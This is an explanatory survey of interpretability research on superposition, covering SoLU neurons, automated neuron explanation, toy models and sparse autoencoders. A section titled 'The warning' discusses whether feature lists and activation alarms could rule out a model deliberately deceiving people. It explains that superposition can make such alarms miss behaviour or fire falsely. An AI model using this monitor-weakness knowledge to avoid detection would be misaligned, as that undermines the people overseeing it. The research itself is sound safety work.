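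SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n)).

Exponentiating exaggerates differences, so a large value stays nearly unchanged and suppresses smaller ones. The values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron is therefore mostly preserved, while one spread over many neurons nearly disappears. Training should then favour giving each feature its own neuron.

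On its own, the change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like standard models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. With LayerNorm, SoLU models performed about as well as standard ones.

To test whether neurons in SoLU models were easier to interpret, some of the researchers looked at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated each neuron. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from a standard model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In the four smaller sizes, with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible rule for about 35% of neurons in the standard models and about 60% in the SoLU models.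 For example, one neuron activated on numbers only when they counted people, and another on the word "die" only in German text.

The gain matters more for circuits than for single neurons. If each neuron's readability were independent of the others', all three neurons in a chain would be readable 4% of the time at the old rate and 22% at the new one. But the method helped much less in the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Its share of readable neurons rose from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons out of 60, which could be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why. One possibility was that larger models have more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes.

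The more serious problem was LayerNorm. The evaluators looked at activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives them after it. The following example has eight neurons and two features of equal strength, and leaves out LayerNorm's learned scaling factors.

| | Input to SoLU | After SoLU, where the evaluators looked | After LayerNorm, where the model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron | 4 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 3.5 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 2.6 on one neuron, −0.4 on seven |
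| Feature spread over four neurons | 2 on four neurons, 0 on four | 0.44 on four neurons, 0 on four | 1 on four neurons, −1 on four |

In the middle column, the spread-out feature looks like background noise next to the other feature. In the last column, the two vectors have exactly the same length. A network can therefore keep features in superposition at low activations, where people looking for strong activations will miss them, and LayerNorm will scale them back up. This works best when no feature with its own neuron is active, because its large activation would dominate the rescaling.

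Some evidence suggested that the trained models did this. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word. The researcher knew which examples were which, so this check was less careful than the main test. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU might have made some features easier to see by hiding others, and that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood everything.

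They still considered SoLU an improvement, but later became more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to whether it has one meaning overall, especially in models designed to make those activations look consistent. SoLU had thus partly solved an easier problem than the one in *Zoom In*, because tracing circuits requires knowing what a neuron does at every level of activation.

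### Asking GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

Two minutes per neuron is too slow for a large model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to automate the work for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model.

GPT-4 first read passages in which a neuron activated strongly, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week". Then GPT-4 received only this explanation and a set of passages, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if the explanation is no help.

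A stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in detail, asks whether the explanation captures what the neuron contributes to the model. Researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation and compute

1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation).

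An explanation scores 1 if its predictions can replace the neuron's activations perfectly, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most explanations scored poorly. In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". Explanations captured more than half of the variation in activations for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply for larger models.

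A low score has several possible causes, so this figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-2's neurons that have a meaning. The neuron may have many meanings, or a single one that people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed an ordinary meaning. Its explanations were worse than those of human contractors, and more capable explainer models produced better ones.

Bills and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate these causes. They searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, by repeatedly writing an explanation and then adjusting the direction to fit the predictions better. The directions they found had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So the tool could produce high scores in that layer, and some directions were evidently easier to explain than the neurons. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers optimised only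 the directions for the score. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those directions for anything.

### How much of this depended on the tools

The high scores were less reliable than they looked. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they should, and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons did activate. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

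The scoring made such errors easy to miss because it used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. If a neuron activates only on "2000", the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" is wrong half the time. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their explanations implied. In one kind of test, the model completes "The year after 2000 is" while the researchers give a supposed "years" neuron the activation it has for a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change. They found little or no such effect, which is evidence against the model storing the year in that neuron, although the neuron could still be one of many that contribute.

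The tools could also make neurons seem less interpretable than they were. Bills and colleagues asked for one short explanation per neuron, which penalises any neuron with two clear meanings, even though such a neuron is polysemantic but still comprehensible. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports higher correlation scores in three language models with a method that can list several meanings per neuron and revise them. The time limit in the SoLU test had a similar effect to the single explanation, because a neuron failed if its meaning took ten minutes to work out.

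Evidence that many neurons have several meanings also comes from other methods. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee et al. (2023) trained linear probes to detect more than 100 known features in seven language models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, that neuron may be dedicated to it. The probes typically needed combinations of neurons in early layers, but some features of the wider context seemed to have their own neurons in middle layers. This suggests that the difficulty varied within a model and "MLP neurons are uninterpretable" was too broad a claim. Reviewing the 2021 work in February 2023, Olah was relieved that another group had also found that typical neurons in language models were polysemantic, because it meant the failure was not peculiar to Anthropic.

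Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence for superposition, and that researchers often treated it as the default explanation simply because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. They found that performance recovered once LayerNorm let spread-out features through again, and considered this the first real evidence for superposition, though they called it circumstantial. They had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects could account for some of the recovery.

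## 2022: A theory of superposition and the warning that came with it

Researchers could only guess whether polysemantic neurons were a sign of superposition, because nobody had a list of the features that a trained network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the September 2022 paper that contains the six-neuron network, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on features they had invented. They found that these networks store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse.

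### Storing a long list in a short one

Each input to their main model is a list x of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. To recover feature i's value, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i, adds a bias b_i and sets negative results to zero. The length of W_i is about 1 if the network represents feature i and about 0 if it doesn't.

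Training minimises a weighted squared error,

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. A detector for floppy ears, for instance, is worth more than most others to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second grows when their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A linear network does best by keeping the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest.

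The ReLU changes this for inputs with a single active feature. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss is

I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)².

Interference now does no harm if the dot product is negative, or small enough for a negative bias to push it below zero. Features can therefore share dimensions without harm as long as they appear one at a time. They still interfere when several appear together, but this rarely happens if they are sparse.

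### When superposition starts to pay

A network with five dimensions, trained on dense data with 20 features, represented only the five most important ones. As the data became sparser, the less important features appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When the data was very sparse, even the most important features shared dimensions.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop either feature, or it can represent them as +1 and −1. Suppose that the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I (at most 1), and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average value, the expected loss is

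I (p/3 − p²/4).

If it uses +1 and −1, it reconstructs either feature perfectly when the other is absent and makes errors only when both are active. With no bias, its expected loss is

(1 + I) p²/6.

For small p, the first loss is roughly proportional to p and the second to p², so superposition has the lower loss once the features are sparse enough. The losses are equal at p = 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.57 if the features are equally important and 0.16 if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first.

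Among these options, the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1) at the crossing point, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, and found regions where the second feature was absent, in superposition, or alone in its dimension. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, whose comment appears with the paper, solved the case without biases exactly and found that some of the boundary is blurry because the best weights change smoothly there. He also found a solution for dense, important features in which both get nearly the same weight and the network confuses them.

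The change can be gradual for a large network as a whole. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had a clear direction and the others had almost none. The share with a clear direction rose continuously with the network's width until it reached 100%. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

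### Five features on a flat surface

Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent five features in two dimensions. On dense data, the model represented only two features, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The features A to E sit in order around the pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. In this example, each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each output has a bias of −0.447. The dot product of two neighbours is 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, and that of two features 144 degrees apart is 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171. If A alone is active with value 1, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get negative sums, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers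 A exactly.

| Active features, each with value 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, 72° apart | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C, 144° apart | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are both active, they cancel each other. A's sum is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes zero, and the same happens to C. B lies between them and receives 0.447 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.447. Anyone reading the output would wrongly conclude that B was weakly present and that A and C were absent.

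The pentagon is still worthwhile if such pairs are rare. Its total squared error is 0 when one feature is active and averages 1.3 when two are. A network that gave A and B a dimension each and ignored the others would average 0.6 with one active feature and 1.2 with two. If each feature is active 10% of the time, about one in five non-empty inputs contains two or more features. At 1%, about one in fifty does.

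These weights are exact only for inputs of 1 and would turn 0.5 into 0.28. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated the best pentagon for values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when only one feature is active at a time. It has a squared length of 1.370 and a bias of −0.282. It turns 0.5 into 0.40 and 1 into 1.09, but an input of 1 also produces a false 0.14 on each neighbour.

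Other shapes appeared in a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The fractions clustered at values such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. *Spectral Superposition* later derived this kind of structure mathematically, assuming that a trained network uses nearly all of its capacity; that 2026 paper also reports that trained toy models come close to doing so. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that the shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Real features differ in importance and often occur together, and both facts distorted the shapes in their experiments. When two features always occurred together, for example, training tended to place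 them at right angles, which avoids the kind of error that A and C produce.

### How many features fit

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long, mostly empty list from a small number of measurements. Elhage and colleagues used one of its results to limit how much a network can store. If at most k of n features are active at once, a network that recovers every such input accurately needs at least on the order of

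m ≈ k log(n/k)

dimensions. The proof turns the network into a compressed-sensing algorithm. It takes the network's output, keeps the k largest values and finds the exact sparse list that fits h. A known lower bound for such algorithms then applies to the network too. The proof also assumes that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pn, so adding features also adds active ones. The bound becomes m ≈ n p log(1/p), and the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, rather than exponentially, as the formula seems to allow when k is fixed. The number of features per dimension depends heavily on sparsity. If the unknown constant in the bound were 1, the limit would be about 22 features per dimension when each is active 1% of the time, and about 72,000 when each is active once in a million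 inputs.

A network can exceed this limit if it makes errors on some inputs, as the pentagon does. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proved how much difference this makes for features that are either on or off. With n features, d dimensions and suitable directions, a network can identify the active features in almost all random inputs if up to about d/log n are active, but it can do so for every possible input only if up to about √d are active. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 720 and 100 active features, ignoring constants. In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, the width needed to give every feature a direction followed the same formula as the compressed-sensing bound.

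None of these results helps a researcher to find the directions. They concern a network that already has a good W.

### Computing without unpacking

A network that only stores features in superposition might unpack them before using them, which would leave the computation easy to read. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The six-neuron network used two neurons per feature, and at that rate 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features.

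When the features were active all the time, or 30% of the time, each neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons served several. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, yet the network still computed useful approximations. Between these extremes, the same layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic ones tended to serve the most important features. Elhage and colleagues could not measure how much extra computation superposition made possible, because making the inputs sparser also changes the task.

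They worked out much of the mechanism in one of these networks. A single neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½. It passes its activation to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so A's output correctly receives 1, but B's output receives 4. If B is −1, B's output correctly receives 1 and A's receives only ¼. A therefore interferes with B much more than B interferes with A. A second neuron corrects this by pushing B's output below zero when A is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

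Absolute value is only one function, and Elhage and colleagues left open whether it was typical. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied a harder task, in which the network has to say for every pair of features whether both are active. For random directions, n features and k active ones, they found that all the answers are probably correct once the stored vector has more than about

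k (3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))²

dimensions. For a million features with 20 active, this comes to roughly 3,200 dimensions for 500 billion pairs. Each pair still needs its own output unit, so the result limits the width of the stored vector and not the number of neurons. It does suggest that superposition can support far more than absolute values.

### The warning

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a complete list of the model's features would be a promising tool. Researchers might use the list to show that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. It would not show that the model has no such feature, since any model that understands the world probably needs one.

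If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. With superposition, the features lie along an unknown number of directions, and researchers could easily miss one that is active once in ten million tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore described superposition as a clear challenge to the most promising path they could see towards such guarantees. They counted any method of listing all the features as a solution, because once researchers know all the directions, they can use compressed sensing to unfold the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature.

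Five months later, Olah (2023) put the warning more strongly in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, saying that the impact of mechanistic interpretability on safety "is going to rise or fall" on superposition. Without a solution, Olah said, a model might always suddenly show behaviour nobody knew about. Olah was less worried about the size of modern models, since researchers could use AI to automate some of the work. Olah also acknowledged that other valuable work was possible without solving superposition, although the field would "surrender a great deal".

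The warning depends on two claims that no toy model can establish, that large models contain a lot of superposition and that safety requires a complete list of features. An alarm for one kind of behaviour, however, needs only one direction. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that superposition makes even simple alarms unreliable, because unrelated features can have positive dot products with the direction an alarm uses. In the pentagon, an alarm for B would go off whenever A and C were active. How serious this is depends on how often such combinations occur, and researchers can measure an alarm's error rate without a list of features.

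### Three ways out

Researchers could train models without superposition, find the directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Elhage and colleagues thought each approach would work if a worse model was acceptable, but that all three looked very difficult for large language models that had to remain competitive.

Superposition was easy to remove from the toy models by penalizing the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values, though this raised the loss. Superposition had also made the networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, so training on such examples was another possible remedy. This training reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition took alterations 80% as large as the input. Removing superposition from a language model could severely reduce performance because so many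 features are extremely sparse. Language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Giving each such person a neuron would take an enormous number of neurons.

Finding the feature directions after training does not affect the model's performance. It is a sparse-coding problem: each activation vector must be rewritten as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers would have to factor a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, perhaps into a thousand times as many features as neurons. They would not know how many features to look for, and the features they found would not correspond to visible parts of the network. Training could not make the task easier, because it would already have set the amount of superposition. Sparse autoencoders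 later became the main way researchers tried this approach.

The mixed approach would train a model with somewhat less superposition and then look for the directions that remain. Elhage and colleagues argued that the first step should hardly increase the loss, because training settles on the amount of superposition that minimises it, and small changes near a minimum have little effect. The argument only covers small reductions, and they did not know whether a small reduction would make the second step much easier.

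Elhage and colleagues' main reason for hope was the phase change. If superposition only faded gradually, researchers might never get rid of all of it, but a sharp boundary implies that it is completely absent under some conditions. But sparsity is mostly a property of the world that the model learns about. Engineers can't make people mention an obscure person more often, for example, so they would have to move the boundary by changing the model. The team also did not expect a larger model to be enough, since a large fraction of features might remain in superposition at any size.

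They also pointed out that even a poor model without superposition would be useful for research. Its neurons would provide a list of real features, which researchers could look for in normal models.

### Two statements to check later

The other reason for hope was that superposition saves neurons, while the real constraint on a model is computation. If a model spent computation only on active neurons, engineers could replace a neuron that has five meanings with five separate neurons. This would remove the interference and take almost no extra computation, since usually at most one of the five would be active. Mixture-of-experts models partly work this way. They divide their neurons into blocks called experts and run only a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues concluded that these models should have less superposition than ordinary ones. They did not say how to measure superposition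 in a model whose features are unknown, or whether to compare models with equal numbers of neurons or equal computation, so anyone testing the prediction has to decide both.

The second statement concerns single neurons. In the absolute-value network, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. If a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.2 for feature B, B alone cannot raise its activation above 0.2, so stronger activations must involve A. A neuron's strongest activations should therefore indicate a single feature more clearly than its weak ones do.

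Elhage and colleagues had already seen this pattern in language models, including the SoLU neuron for "left" and "right", so the prediction was not risky. Confirming it would also be only modest evidence for superposition, since a detector with a single meaning may respond weakly to things that resemble its target. The opposite finding would be more informative because it would count against this picture of how neurons combine features. Researchers returned to both statements in 2025 and 2026.

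### What a toy model leaves open

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training. But they chose data in which it would be useful, with independent, sparse features that outnumbered the model's dimensions and differed in importance. They acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

"Toy Models of Superposition" connected its theory to real networks by pointing out that they contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. Polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer, and especially common in the first MLP layer of language models. The theory explains these facts well, but researchers already knew them, so the facts could not test it as a new prediction would. In the 2023 talk, Olah extended the explanation to the difference between image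 and language models. Vertical edges appear many times in a single picture, whereas a particular person's name might appear once in a hundred million tokens. Language models also have far more concepts worth representing, so superposition should be more common in them.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. These replications make a programming error unlikely, but they don't make the toy model more realistic. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so the amount of superposition in a toy model depends partly on design choices that may differ in a real network.

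*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a later replication, found that feature directions can also overlap because a network has not trained for long enough. It describes networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still seemed to be in superposition, because each appeared in too few examples for the networks to finish learning it. The rarest features in a large language model's training data also appear only a few times, so some of the overlap in these models might come from unfinished learning rather than a shortage of dimensions.

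## 2022 to 2024: Sparse autoencoders and the claim that superposition was now engineering

On 5 October 2023, Olah wrote that a year earlier superposition had been the most likely reason for mechanistic interpretability to reach a "dead end", and that it was now "primarily an engineering problem". Olah's optimism came from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple method for finding feature directions in a trained model. By then, two groups had used SAEs to extract readable features from small language models.

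### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. An SAE takes an activation vector x from a language model, turns it into a long list f of mostly zeros, and tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the computation is

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b.

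The encoder matrix W_e has one row per feature, and the bias c can keep a feature inactive when the evidence for it is weak. Each column of the dictionary matrix W_d is one feature's direction, with length 1. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a baseline b plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's activation.

Nobody labels any features. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect the activation vectors, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise the average of

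|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the activation of each feature. If λ is too small, many features are active at once and the list is no easier to read than the neurons. If λ is too large, the SAE switches off features needed for accurate reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every activation and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

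Some features die during training. If a feature's sum is negative on every input, the ReLU always outputs zero, so small changes to the feature's weights don't affect the loss, and training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues paused training four times to find features that had not activated for 12,500 steps. They reset each one's weights to point toward an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly, then resumed training.

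The researchers also have to choose how many features the dictionary contains. Nothing in the loss tells them the right number.

### The pentagon again

Suppose a model stores the features A to E in two dimensions as a pentagon, with directions of length 1, and an SAE has already learned all five directions. Every list of activations that rebuilds the input x exactly has zero reconstruction error, so among these lists the loss is lowest for the one with the smallest penalty, which here is the sum of the activations.

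| Active features, each with value 1 | Cost of the true list | Cheapest exact list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A = 1, cost 1 |
| A and B, 72° apart | 2 | A = 1 and B = 1, cost 2 |
| A and C, 144° apart | 2 | B = 0.618, cost 0.618 |

The penalty works as intended in the first two rows. For example, B and E together could produce A's vector, but each would need an activation of 1.618, for a total penalty of 3.236.

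In the last row, A and C add up to a vector of length 2 × cos 72° = 0.618 that points exactly along B. The list with the lowest penalty contains only B, which is absent, and omits A and C, which are present. Better training would not help, because the vector for "A and C" is identical to the vector for "a weak B". Five of the ten possible pairs have this problem. The SAE can only succeed if such pairs are rare, so it depends on sparse inputs just as superposition does. Exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in a layer with thousands of dimensions, but the SAE is still pushed towards the list with the lowest penalty, even when a different list is correct.

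### An old method with a new purpose

Dictionary learning, which means learning such directions from data, is much older than the worry about superposition. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) applied it to small patches of photographs of natural scenes. They looked for a dictionary that could rebuild each patch from a few entries. The resulting entries were mostly short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

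Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in many language systems. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (clothing, a drawn match, fastening something), and that sparse coding can recover those senses. The later problem of polysemantic neurons is similar, with neurons in place of words. Bricken and colleagues also credit Subramanian and colleagues with using a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings.

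Zeyu Yun and colleagues (2021) extended dictionary learning to transformers, using one dictionary for all the layers of a model's residual stream. They found many interpretable features a year before the toy models gave researchers a reason to expect more features than dimensions. The method already existed when the 2022 theory made it look like a possible answer to a declared obstacle.

### A good result on fake data

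Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried SAEs on artificial activation vectors within months of the toy-model paper. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described the test in December 2022. They built the vectors from known feature directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

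The SAE recovered the real directions almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times too large. The researchers had thought it might find directions that lowered its loss without matching the real ones. The sparsity penalty also did not need careful tuning, since values across nearly a factor of ten worked.

The results from a real model were much less clear. Without a list of true features, the researchers had to rely on two signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data: dead features in oversized dictionaries, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. In a small six-layer language model, even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different things.

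Sharkey and colleagues treated this as very weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. They warned that, if so, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough, and regretted giving a number because many people had read too much into it. The concern about cost remained, however. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters.

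Anthropic's interpretability team was also cautious, writing in *Circuits Updates* in May 2023 that solutions to superposition would not be "extremely low-hanging fruit". The team had found sparse decompositions that suggested simple hypotheses, but it could not tell whether they were the truth about the model or just a convenient way of looking at it that might hide other features. It also found SAEs fragile and sensitive to their settings.

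In the same update, the team proposed a test based on the total information needed to store a dictionary and its lists of activations. Bigger dictionaries take more information to store, but they allow sparser lists, which take less. On artificial data, the total had a visible turning point at the true number of features. The team wrote that finding such a turning point in real data would be significant evidence that real features existed. By October, Bricken and colleagues had seen no compelling sign of one in real data, and the measure generally did not track how interpretable the features were, but the team had become more optimistic for other reasons.

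### September 2023: SAEs on the residual stream

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Training each SAE took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers scored the features with the automated method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2's neurons, and compared them with the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods.

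SAE features scored far higher in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one early-layer dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

The group also intervened on the features. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as in "let's". Another experiment used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers replaced the activations of selected features with those from a sentence containing a different name. They needed to change fewer SAE features than standard statistical components to shift the model's prediction equally far towards the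 new name. These interventions were better evidence than a readability score, because a readable feature might be only a by-product of the text.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a scalable method can resolve superposition in language models, but three of their own findings make this seem premature. When they replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, as if it had to choose each next token from 40 equally likely options instead of 25. Dictionaries with fewer features than the activation space had dimensions scored about as well for interpretability as larger ones, so readable features alone did not show that the model was using superposition. And as the researchers varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction error and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate a natural decomposition.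 They considered this some evidence against there being a single correct decomposition.

Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results on MLP layers, the original obstacle. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but in the middle and later layers so many features died that a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer live features than neurons.

### What Anthropic tried first

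Bricken and colleagues investigated all three approaches to solving superposition that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, and gave up on two before settling on sparse autoencoders.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) describes an attempt to build models without superposition, which the researchers abandoned before turning to sparse autoencoders. They had expected such models to perform worse but be easy to read. They trained models with increasingly sparse activations, until only one neuron was active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

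They explained this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, and each feature is always followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess between three. Its average loss is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is

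ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training with the loss function that language models use favours polysemantic neurons, though training with squared error need not. The result also shows that a neuron can have several meanings without any superposition, although researchers had often treated the two as one idea. Removing superposition would therefore not have been enough to make neurons readable.

They also gave up on standard dictionary-learning algorithms, which search for the best list of activations separately for each input. These overfitted, and the team worried that algorithms that search harder than the model can might recover features the model cannot read. An SAE's encoder does a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should find roughly what the model can.

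### October 2023: 512 neurons and 4,096 features

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* was a very small transformer, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

The most detailed example in "Towards Monosemanticity" is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic script. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a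 feature whose activations correlated with this one at 0.91.

They had picked that feature because it was easy to check. To assess ordinary features, one of the researchers rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rubric awarded up to 14 points for the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how well it fitted the activations and the feature's effect on the output, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

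The rater saw examples from the whole range of activations, from barely active to maximal. This fixed the main weakness of the SoLU test, which had looked only at strong activations. But the only rater was a member of the team, and the sample covered just 162 features and neurons. Features also did better than neurons in automated tests, though by a smaller margin. In 74% of cases, a language model given a feature's description could pick out which tokens the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

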